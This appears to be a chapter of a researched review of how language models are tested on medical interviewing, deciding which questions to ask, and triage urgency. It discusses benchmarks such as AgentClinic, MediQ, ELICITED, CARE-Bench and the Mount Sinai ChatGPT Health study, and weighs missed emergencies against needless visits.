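A common measure of how uncertain a list is comes from information theory. Entropy is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each condition. It is zero when one condition is certain and grows as the probabilities even out. The expected gain from a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, weighted by how likely each answer is:

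- Headache: 0.779 − (0.233 × 0.965 + 0.767 × 0.376) ≈ 0.27 bits
- Insulin: 0.779 − (0.019 × 1.378 + 0.981 × 0.716) ≈ 0.05 bits

The headache question narrows the list about five times as much as the insulin question. But people with migraine and people with a stomach infection can usually both stay at home, so the answer rarely changes the advice. It moves the probability of ketoacidosis from 1% to either 0.4% or 1.2%, whereas a yes to the insulin question raises it to 47% and a no lowers it to 0.1%. An adviser who cares about urgency should ask about insulin first, even though 981 of the 1,000 people will say no. In practice, a doctor would ask a broader question about long-term illnesses and regular medicines, which also covers many other dangers.

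The same logic applies to deciding when to stop asking questions. Once a vomiting patient says that he takes insulin and has skipped a dose, more questions mostly delay his trip to hospital. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) is one of the few tests that score this decision. The model may ask up to 20 questions, one at a time, and a physician answers for the patient. In urgent cases, the evaluators judge whether the model stopped early enough. They also deduct marks for technical terms that a patient wouldn't know and for putting several unrelated questions in one message.

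### From vignette to conversation

CRAFT-MD, which Johri and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, measures how much accuracy a model loses when it has to interview the patient itself. According to Harvard Medical School, where several of the researchers work, the team tested four models on 2,000 vignettes from 12 medical specialties. A second model played the patient, a third graded the diagnosis, and human experts then reviewed the results.

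All four models did well on exam-style questions, but their accuracy fell when they had to interview the patient or when they had to name the diagnosis without answer options. They did worse in a live exchange than when they read a summary of a conversation, which suggests that some of the loss arises after the patient has given the facts. *A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* applied the method to neurosurgery board questions and also found a drop.

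*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2024) turned MedQA questions into simulated clinic visits. The model under test plays the doctor, a second model plays the patient, a third returns test results on request, and a fourth checks the final diagnosis. The doctor model has 20 exchanges to reach a diagnosis. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right in 62.1% of cases, GPT-4 in 51.6% and Llama 3 70B in 19%. Models' scores on the original exam questions poorly predicted their scores in the simulated visits.

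These drops overstate the difficulty of asking questions, because the format also removes the answer options and makes the model decide which tests to order. Scores also depend on the number of exchanges allowed and on which model plays the patient. GPT-4's accuracy was 52% with 20 exchanges, 25% with 10, and slightly below 52% with 30. It was 46% when Mixtral, a smaller model, played the patient instead of GPT-4.

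The models in both tests are now more than two years old. Newer tests show which parts of the interview still go wrong.

### Answering before asking

In *MediQ*, Li, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) tested whether models ask questions at all. They cut each MedQA case down to the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and kept the answer options. A program simulating the patient held the rest of the facts. Models never asked questions unless the prompt explicitly invited them to. When the prompt let them either ask or answer at each turn, every model answered most cases without asking a question.

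| What the model had | Llama 3 70B | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer options only | 46.3% | 36.7% |
| Age, sex and main complaint as well | 58.5% | 45.6% |
| The same, with permission to ask | 55.1% | 42.2% |
| The same, with the best confidence check | 60.9% | 50.2% |
| The full case | 84.7% | 55.8% |

Llama 3 70B scored 46.3% with no information about the patient, so leakage and hints in the answer options probably raise every score in the table.

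Both models did slightly worse when they were allowed to ask questions. The best remedy was a separate step in which the model wrote out its reasons and rated its confidence on a five-point scale, repeated this three times, and averaged the ratings. If the average was too low, it asked another question. This helped, but for Llama 3 70B it closed less than a tenth of the gap between performance on the bare complaint and on the full case.

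Current chatbots do ask questions, but they often give advice before the patient has answered. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues sent their four cases to models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each case began with a short message that was vague or sounded harmless, and the signs of danger appeared in later turns. Of the 12 first replies, 9 gave home-care advice and 8 asked at least three questions relevant to urgency. All three models suggested treatment for a muscle strain to a woman with calf pain who had just made a long journey and so might have had a blood clot.

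The order of advice and questions matters because a sick person may stop reading. In one example, ChatGPT gave the vomiting patient a list of bland foods and a list of warning signs before asking four questions at the end, including one about major medical conditions. Someone who already suspected food poisoning might have closed the chat by then. The models did better when the opening message sounded alarming. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warning signs and questions.

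A short instruction corrected the order by telling the model to ask the few questions most likely to change its judgement of urgency, correct any risky plan, recommend a level of care and write a summary for a clinician. With this instruction, none of the 12 first replies gave home-care advice, and all 12 asked at least three relevant questions. The experiment was small, with one run of each case per model and condition, and no doctors for comparison. It shows that developers can change this behaviour with a short instruction, but not how often chatbots behave this way with the public.

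### Asking about the wrong things

A model that asks questions earlier may still not ask the right one. In the runs above, the patient's later messages followed a script, so the dangerous facts came out whatever the model asked. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated two cases with a simulated patient who gave medical facts only in answer to questions. In the calf-pain case, questions brought out the long car ride in all six runs. In the other case, they brought out the patient's diabetes in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. In the remaining runs, the diabetes came out only when the patient mentioned the skipped insulin, as scripted. All three models then recognised the danger, so they had the relevant medical knowledge.

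One possible reason is that asking about diabetes seldom narrows the list of possible diagnoses for a vomiting patient like the one in the invented example. A model that chooses the questions that are usually most informative will therefore tend to leave it out. Instructing the model to ask every patient about long-term illnesses and regular medicines might work better than a general instruction to look for danger, but this experiment did not test that.

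Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026), in *ELICITED*, used a much larger set of cases to measure what models learn by questioning patients. They simulated conversations from 4,041 emergency-department records. The model starts with what a triage nurse would see, such as age and vital signs, and the simulated patient is given the symptoms, medicines and history. A program matches each fact the patient reveals to the record and notes when it first came up.

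All 11 models drew out about 19% of the patient's facts after two questions and about 53% after six. After ten questions, they ranged from 58% to 68%. GLM-4.7-Flash, a small open model, reached 68.0%, ahead of GPT-5.6 at 66.1% and Claude Fable 5 at 63.9%. Models that mixed specific questions about symptoms with open ones, such as whether anything else was wrong, tended to draw out more facts by the end.

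One weakness of the measure is that it counts every fact equally. The average record lists about seven facts about home medicines, and a nurse with a short queue to clear has little reason to collect them all. A model that asked about blood thinners but skipped vitamins could interview patients better and still get a lower score.

Training can improve the questions a model asks. *Note2Chat* (2026) rebuilt interviews from the medical notes of 4,972 patients and trained a model on them. The training treats each turn as a separate decision about what to ask next and rewards questions for the information they bring in. The trained model beat GPT-4o by 58% in information gathering and 43% in diagnosis. These are relative gains, so the 43% could mean an improvement in diagnosis from 35% to 50%, and GPT-4o is an old model.

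A model may diagnose better after such training because it asks better questions or because it reasons better about the answers. *ALFA* (2025) separates the two by replacing only the part of the MediQ system that writes questions. The parts that decide when to stop and which answer to give stay the same, so any change in accuracy comes from the questions. When Li and colleagues had models write out their reasons for being unsure, the timing of questions improved little, but the questions themselves were better. For example, a model that noted it knew nothing about a patient's liver then asked about yellow skin and dark urine.

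### Not using the answers

A model can obtain the decisive fact and still not change its answer. ELICITED tests this by giving every model the same completed conversations and asking it to rate each patient's urgency on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level scale that most US emergency departments use. Zhu and colleagues measured agreement with the recorded level using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

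GLM-4.7-Flash, the best at drawing out facts, scored 0.05. Claude Fable 5 drew out fewer facts but scored 0.52, the highest of any model, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.40. A hospital that wanted a model to interview patients and then judge how urgent their cases are would have to test each ability separately or use a different model for each job.

Srirag, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence*, tracked models' urgency ratings over the course of a conversation. They used 425 emergency records, spread almost evenly over the five urgency levels, with simulated conversations between a nurse and each patient. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, rated the urgency after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint, and at four later points.

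When the models read the whole record at once, their kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.70. In the conversations, every model scored lower at every point, and reading more of the conversation did not improve the scores. Deleting the turns about the chief complaint changed the scores, but deleting turns from the middle of the conversation barely did. The models had not overlooked the later facts, since they could infer the chief complaint from the rest of the conversation, and Claude and GPT could list its warning signs.

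Srirag and colleagues call this anchoring, psychologists' term for giving too much weight to whatever comes first. But when they moved the chief complaint to the end of the conversation, the models' final scores returned to normal, so the complaint seems to dominate more because of its content than its position. Rearranging the conversation would not help a model that relies too heavily on "chest pain" wherever the words appear.

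Later evidence lowered the probability that the four open models gave to the correct urgency level, typically to between a half and a sixth of its starting value by the end of the conversation. The models may have become more certain without becoming more accurate.

Three emergency clinicians and the six models read 50 of the conversations and could choose when to commit to a rating. The clinicians tended to wait for later turns and scored between 0.89 and 0.94. The models mostly committed a quarter or half of the way through the remaining conversation, and the best scored 0.30. The clinicians' near-perfect agreement with the recorded ratings is surprising, because Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits that classed 32.2% of urgency ratings as wrong. Simulated conversations may be tidier than real ones and make the recorded rating easier to guess, but the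 models had the same advantage.

Srirag and colleagues tried to improve the results by turning on the models' reasoning modes, telling them to plan before answering, and taking the majority vote of five answers. Two of the smaller models improved slightly with one of these methods, and the others did worse with all of them. The flat pattern also appeared in 50 conversations that two experienced emergency clinicians wrote by hand, so it does not depend on text from a language model.

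Rewriting the conversation may be more promising. In MediQ, Li and colleagues deleted GPT-3.5's repeated questions and turned the patient's answers into an ordinary paragraph. The model's accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to 2.3 points above its score when it asked no questions. It used the same facts better when they were written as a vignette. This fits the CRAFT-MD result on summaries, and a developer could build the step into a chatbot. Nobody has shown that it would solve the problem in the 2026 models, which had trouble weighing evidence even when they could extract it.

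### Ordering tests at a cost

Doctors also have to decide which tests are worth ordering. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Microsoft, 2025) turns 304 of the *NEJM* case conferences into step-by-step puzzles. The model starts with a brief description and can ask questions or order tests, each of which adds to a running bill. A gatekeeper program releases the results. If the model orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because a refusal would suggest that the real doctors hadn't thought the test worthwhile.

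Microsoft also built a system called MAI-DxO, in which a language model plays several doctors with different roles who decide together which questions to ask or tests to order. It was more accurate than the same kind of model used alone and spent less on tests. With OpenAI's o3, it diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, while a group of practising doctors averaged about 20%.

That comparison is unfair to the doctors, who were generalists and had to work without search engines or colleagues. In practice, a general doctor faced with such a patient would look things up or refer the patient to a specialist. The models may also have seen the cases in training, as with any test built on published case conferences. Every case has an unusual diagnosis, so the benchmark can measure how much a system spends on finding a rare disease, but not how often it would order expensive tests for people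 with nothing seriously wrong.

The comparison between MAI-DxO and a single model is more useful because both were tested on the same cases under the same rules. It suggests that some of the waste comes from how a model organises its search, and that developers can reduce this waste without training a new model.

### Interviews with actors

Google designed its system AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) for medical conversations and tested it in a format similar to the practical exams doctors take. *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence* describes the test as a remote clinical examination in which clinicians and patient participants judged history-taking, diagnosis, management, communication and empathy. Trained actors played patients in 159 scenarios and typed messages to either AMIE or one of 20 primary-care doctors, without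 knowing which.

AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists who read the consultations rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures, and the actors rated it higher on 25 of 26. Its advantage in diagnosis seems to have come from interpreting the answers, since it was about as accurate when it worked from the doctors' conversations as from its own. AMIE was therefore roughly as good as the doctors at getting the facts. The general-purpose models did much worse in the tests above, though the cases and scoring differ.

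The format favoured AMIE, because doctors rarely consult by typing and could not see or hear the patient. A language model can also write a long, sympathetic reply in seconds, which probably helped AMIE's empathy ratings more than its diagnoses.

Like other simulated patients, the actors knew the whole case, while a real patient may not know that his "sugar problem" is related to his vomiting. Hua and colleagues add that such tests start with a case that researchers have already shaped, so they provide little evidence about vague or misleading first messages. Google has since tested AMIE with real patients before a clinic visit, which matters because Bean and colleagues found that results with simulated users poorly predicted how real users fared.

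## Judging urgency and recognising emergencies

Someone with worrying symptoms can often wait for a diagnosis but has to decide right away whether to go to hospital. On 7 January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool meant, among other things, to advise people on how soon to see a clinician. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, began testing that advice.

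### The ChatGPT Health test

Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, wrote 30 scenarios in two versions each, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as vital signs and laboratory results. They varied the patient's race and sex, whether there was a barrier to care such as a lack of insurance, and whether someone had offered a misleading opinion ("My friend said it's nothing serious"). This produced 16 variants of each of the resulting 60 vignettes, or 960 answers.

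Each prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters. Three physicians set the reference answers and agreed closely, but all three were study authors and worked from guidelines that one of them had collected. The table covers the half of the vignettes that had only one acceptable answer and leaves out the half that had two neighbouring ones.

| Reference answer | Vignettes | Answers | Correct |
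|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35.2% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93.0% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 76.9% |
| D: go to the emergency department | 4 | 64 | 48.4% |

For patients who could stay at home, ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 64.8% of its answers, mostly by suggesting a scheduled appointment, and never recommended the emergency department. It under-triaged 51.6% of the emergencies, which was the figure reported in the news. In a separate test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a torn aorta), it gave 128 answers and under-triaged in none of them.

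One of the missed emergencies was a 36-year-old with asthma who was wheezing and had used a rescue inhaler four times without relief. In one version, the patient's blood carbon dioxide was slightly high. People having an asthma attack usually breathe fast, which lowers carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests that they are tiring. ChatGPT Health explained that the result was an early sign of poor ventilation, but then noted that the patient could still speak in full sentences and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It recognised the warning sign but gave it too little weight, much like the models in the previous section that could list warning signs without changing their urgency ratings.

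Misleading opinions affected the answers mainly in the borderline vignettes. The chosen letter shifted in 13.3% of answers with such an opinion and 3.3% without one. The paper's abstract emphasises shifts towards less urgent care, but these made up only 21 of the 40 shifts, and the misleading opinions included false alarms as well as false reassurance. Almost all the shifted answers were still acceptable. The study found no significant effect of race or sex, but it recorded too few errors to rule one out.

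The researchers also checked whether ChatGPT Health displayed its crisis banner, which links to the US 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. They wrote seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again in two versions each. The banner appeared for 4 of the 14 vignettes and in none of the 160 answers to the other ten. For one 27-year-old who had thought of a method, it appeared in all 16 answers when the message described only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal blood results, which don't make a suicidal person any safer.

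The alert banner appeared for one of the six vignettes in which the patient had a method in mind and, by subtraction, three of the other eight. This is thin evidence for the claim by Girish Nadkarni, the study's senior author, in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The evidence that the banner is unreliable is much stronger, and unreliability alone is a serious fault in a safety feature.

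OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study's design "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company told CNBC that the tool is for continuing conversations, in which users add context and ask follow-up questions. In Health Tech World's *ChatGPT Health ‘could feasibly lead to unnecessary harm and death’, expert warns*, OpenAI welcomed independent research and said it keeps updating the model.

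Ramaswamy and colleagues anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a tool that under-triages when given clean clinical information is unlikely to do better with the incomplete accounts that patients give. But a patient can answer questions, and the study's prompt told the model to choose a letter even if it would normally ask for more information. Researchers therefore have to measure whether a conversation would improve or worsen triage.

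### The four vignettes behind the 51.6%

Only four of the 60 vignettes were unambiguous emergencies. They describe two patients, the one with asthma and a 23-year-old with type 1 diabetes and early diabetic ketoacidosis (the build-up of acids described in the previous section). Each vignette produced 16 answers.

| Vignette | Under-triaged answers, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 |
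| Asthma, with findings | 13 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 |
| Ketoacidosis, with findings | 5 |

The 51.6% error rate is 33 wrong answers out of 64, and 28 of the 33 concern asthma. ChatGPT Health sent the patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department in 27 of 32 answers, so Healthcare Brew was wrong to report that it didn't tell such patients to go to hospital. The five errors are still worrying, because the model made them despite having laboratory results that confirmed the condition. It described the ketoacidosis as mild and treated the normal potassium as reassuring.

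Repeating a vignette 16 times gives a better estimate for that vignette but little information about other emergencies. If the researchers had counted their four textbook emergencies in the main result, the under-triage rate would have been 33 of 192, or 17%. If they had written more cases like the asthma one, it could have been close to 90%. Neither set of cases is a sample of the emergencies people bring to a chatbot, so no single percentage can describe how often ChatGPT Health misses one. The results suggest that it handles immediately obvious emergencies better than those where the danger lies in how the illness is developing.

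### The same cases in four formats

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the same 60 vignettes to six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used only the simplest of the 16 variants, which had no misleading opinion and no barrier to care.

They presented each vignette in four formats. The first was the original prompt, which asked for a letter and banned clarifying questions. The second kept the wording of the case but removed those instructions, so the model answered in free text. For the other two, a language model rewrote each case as a patient might tell it, without adding or removing facts, and the tested models answered once in free text and once with a single letter and no explanation. Two language models converted the free-text answers to letters. A doctor with emergency experience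 checked the rewritten cases, and the researchers replaced eight of them.

| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's words | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

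Overall accuracy varied by less than 6 points, but under-triage of the emergencies tripled from the first format to the third. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage had received a C. For example, when the ketoacidosis vignette had no laboratory results, the models typically said it looked like ketoacidosis and told the patient to check his glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them.

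The scale has no letter for "today". The converters had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so this advice usually became "within 24–48 hours". They also disagreed about the six free-text answers to the original wording of that vignette, in which one converter counted one emergency recommendation and the other counted five.

A keyword search suggested that 60% of the free-text answers made going to hospital conditional on something the model did not know, and that 37% asked the patient a question. Doctors give similar advice by telephone. But conditional advice leaves more to the patient than a plain instruction does, and someone who feels sick and has no ketone meter may lose track of the conditions. Neither the letters nor the converted free text can show whether the patient would have gone to hospital.

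The researchers also acknowledge that their experiment cannot fully separate a change in scoring from a change in advice, because the models generated a new answer for each format. Some models may have been less likely to recommend the emergency department in free-text answers.

The models scored poorly on the asthma vignette without findings in every format, choosing the emergency department in 4 of 12 answers to the original prompt, 2 of 12 with a letter only and none of 12 in free text. Either the models share a blind spot or the reference answer is too strict. The doctor who checked the rewritten cases thought it was too strict for someone who could still speak in full sentences. Among 15 contested answers, chosen partly because they were hard to score, this doctor's own view of the right urgency fell within the reference range for only 6. The doctor is also an author of the study, and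 one opinion is not enough to overturn the three behind the reference answer, but the doctor's view does show that some of the "errors" are disagreements between doctors.

The replication also reversed the team's earlier claim. The first version of their paper, *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, tested 17 new scenarios that language models had helped to write. Models scored 6.4 points higher when they replied in free text to messages in patients' words than they did in the exam format. On one asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it wrote freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from none to all 25, while two Claude models were right every time in both formats.

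On the original vignettes, models scored slightly lower with patients' wording and free-text answers than with the exam format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues therefore withdrew the general claim that natural interaction restores triage performance, and changed "not model capability" in the title to "not only model capability". They attribute the reversal to differences in the cases, an earlier design that changed several things at once, and the step that converts free-text answers into lettered ones.

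The replication did not test ChatGPT Health, which wasn't available in the researchers' region. It therefore shows only that other models do not reproduce a stable 51.6%, not that OpenAI's product is safe. On the simplest variants, ChatGPT Health performed about as well as the six models. It had under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes and scored 80.0% on all 60.

The replication's 17% may be too low, because the variants it left out may be the harder ones. An earlier run included all 16 variants. When the ketoacidosis case was given without laboratory results, Claude Opus 4.6 sent the patient to the emergency department in all 8 answers if nobody had offered a misleading opinion, but in only 1 of 8 if somebody had. GPT-5.2 sent the patient there every time. A relative's remark can therefore change some models' advice even in a clear emergency.

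### Where the format takes effect

Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, tested three small open-weight models, whose internal workings researchers can inspect, on the same vignettes. The answer format affected the models differently. On cases written in patients' words, the smaller of two Gemma 3 models scored 55.0% when choosing a letter and 71.7% in free text, while the larger one scored 81.7% and 71.7%. Qwen3-8B also did worse in free text, though not significantly.

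The researchers trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from a model's internal activity whether a case was an emergency. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the probe scored between 0.95 and 1.00 in both formats while the models read the case. Just before the models chose a letter, it scored 0.87 and 0.84 for the two Gemma models and 0.53 for Qwen. The information about urgency was therefore present while the models read, but weaker when they answered. Internal features that respond to medical text were inactive just before the models answered. In the Gemma models, the features that pushed towards one letter or another mostly responded to the list of options.

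Some of this result follows from the design, because the models process text from left to right and a list of options placed after the case cannot affect how they process the case. The near-perfect probe scores are probably too high, because most of the 60 vignettes come in pairs with the same reference answer, and the researchers tested the probe on one vignette at a time while its twin stayed in the training data. Changing the features linked to the format altered at most 2 of 60 answers, so the study shows where the format effect appears but not what causes it.

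The smaller Gemma model often chose "see a doctor in the next few weeks" when the answer was "within 24–48 hours". When the researchers shuffled which letter stood for which option, its accuracy rose from 55.0% to 69.8%, almost the same as its accuracy in free text. This fits evidence from exam questions that shuffling answers can change a model's score.

### Psychiatric emergencies

Doctors can often judge how urgent a physical illness is from vital signs and blood tests, but psychiatric urgency depends mostly on what the person says and does. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested models from eight companies on 112 vignettes. Two psychiatrists chose 28 kinds of situation, such as depression with self-neglect, and GPT-5.4 wrote each one at four levels of urgency: routine, within a week, within 24–48 hours,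 and immediate. Claude Opus 4.6 then turned each vignette into one long message from the patient or a relative that included every fact needed for the decision.

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), always by recommending care within 24–48 hours. Measured against the judgement of practising clinicians, the under-triage rate was 8.1%. Of the 786 wrong answers, 763 were too urgent. Accuracy was 94.4% for emergencies but 19.6% for cases that needed assessment within a week.

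In Mount Sinai's announcement, Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School, who took no part in the ChatGPT Health study, says language models are "least safe at the clinical extremes". The psychiatric results don't support that as a general rule, because the chatbots were best at the most urgent level. Some of the difference may come from the vignettes, since a message written to contain every sign of an emergency is easier to classify than a slowly worsening asthma attack.

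The missed emergencies partly resemble the asthma case. The chatbots often recognised that a person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but chose a less urgent level because there was no suicidal intent or violence. They rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so asking a chatbot how sure it was would not have caught any of these errors.

When the researchers removed the definitions of the four levels and asked for a one-sentence recommendation, the chatbots still recommended immediate care in 96.2% of emergencies. Free text did not increase under-triage here, although it had in the replication of the ChatGPT Health test. One likely reason is that a single sentence with a time limit leaves little room for conditions.

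Clinicians also find the middle levels hard to judge. Fifty clinicians rated the vignettes, and pairs who rated the same one agreed 63% of the time, less often for the middle levels than for the extremes. Some of the chatbots' apparent over-triage may therefore reflect debatable reference answers. However, the chatbots' accuracy was lowest at the "within a week" level even on the cases where clinicians largely agreed.

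Two of the researchers work for Microsoft, which makes the rival Copilot Health and paid for the clinicians' ratings. The study tested the models directly rather than through the consumer products, so it provides no evidence about crisis banners.

The paper also cites a result for OpenEvidence, the search tool for doctors, on the ChatGPT Health vignettes. OpenEvidence under-triaged 25% of the emergencies when it had only symptoms and none when it also had clinical findings. ChatGPT Health, by contrast, did slightly worse with findings than without them.

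### Deciding whether there is enough information

All these tests required a decision from a single message. In *CARE-BENCH* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026), asking a question can be the right answer. The benchmark contains 500 cases reconstructed from published medical dialogues and consultations, and each case reveals the patient's information in one to three steps. After each step, the model writes a reply, and GPT-5.5 sorts it into one of four actions: asking for more information, or recommending self-care, non-urgent professional care or urgent care.

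Eleven models were tested on 269 such steps. Without instructions, their replies matched the reference action in 33% to 52% of steps. A short instruction to be brief, safe and clear about the next action raised the range to 46% to 64%. When the reference action was to ask for more information, the replies matched it in only 19.0% of cases without the instruction and 33.5% with it. The most common reply was advice to see a doctor non-urgently.

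Sending a patient with vague symptoms to a doctor too early matters less than recommending home remedies to a patient who needs urgent care, because the doctor will probably ask the missing questions, while the patient at home may never be asked them. On the public half of the test, accuracy with the instruction averaged 58.4% over all steps and 73.9% at the final step of each case, when the patient had revealed everything. The mix of actions at the final steps differs from the mix over all steps, but the gap suggests that the models are better at judging a complete account than at noticing that an account is incomplete.

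The benchmark limited replies to roughly 225 words, which may have affected 14.3% of the replies written without the instruction. Chatbots often put questions at the end of a long answer, so the limit could have cut off some of the questions the test was meant to detect. GPT-5.5 helped write the cases, sorted the replies and was one of the models tested. Two human reviewers checked a sample of the replies and agreed with its sorting on 95% and 85% of them.

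### Missed emergencies and needless visits

A model that recommends urgent care more readily will miss fewer emergencies but send more people to hospital needlessly. For example, in CARE-Bench with the short instruction, GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care in 9.8% of urgent cases and recommended it in 16.5% of non-urgent cases. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to recommend it in 23.5% of urgent cases and recommended it in 8.3% of non-urgent cases.

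Suppose 1,000 people consult each model and 20 of them need urgent care (an invented proportion).

| Model | Urgent cases missed, out of 20 | Needless urgent advice, out of 980 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2 | 162 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 81 |

Before rounding, GPT-5.5 finds 2.7 more urgent cases and gives 80 more people needless urgent advice, or about 29 for each additional case. In general, if a share π of users need urgent care, the exchange rate is

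(difference in needless urgent advice ÷ difference in missed cases) × (1 − π) ÷ π

If 2% of users need urgent care, GPT-5.5 would recommend (8.2 ÷ 13.7) × (0.98 ÷ 0.02) ≈ 29 more needless visits than Claude Haiku 4.5 for each additional emergency it catches. This number falls to about 5 if one user in ten needs urgent care, as might happen on an emergency telephone line, and rises to about 600 if only one in 1,000 does. Someone who thinks a missed emergency is 100 times as bad as a needless visit should prefer GPT-5.5 in the first two settings and Claude Haiku 4.5 in the third.

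This is a reason for developers to set the level of caution separately for each use. The rates are rough because the test included only 51 urgent steps, of which GPT-5.5 missed 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 missed 12. Real users' cases may also be harder or easier than those in the test.

Needless visits crowd emergency departments and delay care for people who need it, and users may start to ignore a chatbot that always recommends urgent care.

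A model that ranks cases by urgency more accurately can reduce both under-triage and over-triage. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three recent models on breathing problems, with 150 answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4.7% of its answers and over-triaged in 5.3%, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged in 13.3% and over-triaged in 7.3%. Grok made more errors of both kinds, so making it more cautious would not be enough to match ChatGPT. ChatGPT-5.5 still under-triaged in 4 of its 50 answers to high-risk scenarios.

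*Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, an older study of 37 emergency-department patients, shows a similar gain between model generations. ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe triage advice for 41% of the patients and ChatGPT 4.0 for 22%, while overly cautious advice rose only from 0% to 3%. Ada, a conventional symptom checker, gave unsafe advice for 14%.

Weilnhammer and colleagues found that their 15 chatbots ranked the psychiatric cases in a similar order but set different thresholds between urgency levels. The chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. Some of the excess caution could be removed without retraining. If a chatbot regularly answers "within 24–48 hours" for cases that need care within a week, a program can move its answer down a level. The researchers worked out such rules for each chatbot and tested them on reworded messages. Accuracy improved, and the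 chatbots recognised no fewer emergencies. Because the reworded messages described the same vignettes, the rules might work less well on new patients.

ChatGPT Health is a harder case because it underestimated the urgency of emergencies and overestimated that of mild cases. Making it more cautious overall would catch more emergencies but also send more healthy people to the doctor. Much of its over-triage came from missing information, though, and sending someone to be tested is sensible when there is no test result. It told a 24-year-old with a mild sore throat to see a doctor in 13 of 16 answers when it had only the symptoms, and in none when the message included a negative strep test.

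### Nurses, doctors and lay people

Nurses already judge urgency without seeing the patient when they answer telephone advice lines. A nurse chooses a guideline for the main complaint and works through its questions, starting with the most dangerous possibilities. The first "yes" determines where and how soon the patient should get care. For vomiting, one question is whether the vomit contains red blood or black material that looks like coffee grounds.

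Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, built a program that has GPT-5.2 follow the same procedure. The model picks the guideline and answers its questions from a written note, and ordinary code then uses the answers to determine the disposition. The program matched the reference answer in 95% of 566 scenarios with 14 possible dispositions. GPT-5.2 without the guidelines matched it in 47% and over-triaged 44%, so it under-triaged about 9%. On a subset of 50 scenarios, the program scored 98%, and a panel of five nurses gave the correct disposition 94.4% of the time.

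The comparison favours anyone who follows the guidelines. The guidelines' publisher wrote the scenarios, each to test one guideline question, and the program's developers work with that publisher. A disposition that differs from the guideline counts as wrong even if another doctor would accept it. The nurses reviewed the scenarios as part of the quality checks, so 94.4% is a poor estimate of their accuracy on live calls. In the study of five million emergency visits cited in the previous section, a third of urgency ratings were wrong, but those nurses had to gather the facts themselves and worked under pressure.

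The program also treats anything the note does not mention as absent. That is reasonable when a nurse has written the note after asking the right questions. But if a patient types only that he is throwing up, the program would conclude that he doesn't take insulin. To use guidelines with the public, a chatbot would have to ask patients the questions in the guidelines instead of assuming the answer is no.

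For someone at home, the alternative to a chatbot is often their own judgement or a friend's. Suppose that, of 100 people having an emergency, 60 would go to hospital without any advice, and a chatbot correctly tells 80% of each group to go. If everyone follows the advice, 80 people go, though 12 who would have gone stay at home. If people believe the reassurance but ignore the warnings, only 48 go, and the chatbot has done harm despite being right 80% of the time. (These numbers are invented.)

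The triage tests above compared the models with reference answers set by clinicians, and none of the vignette tests measured what lay people would have done. Bean and colleagues did ask lay people, including some who were not given a chatbot.

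## Members of the public consulting a chatbot in a randomised study

Between August and October 2024, Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to one of three chatbots or to a control group, and balanced each group to resemble the national adult population. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service (NHS) website.

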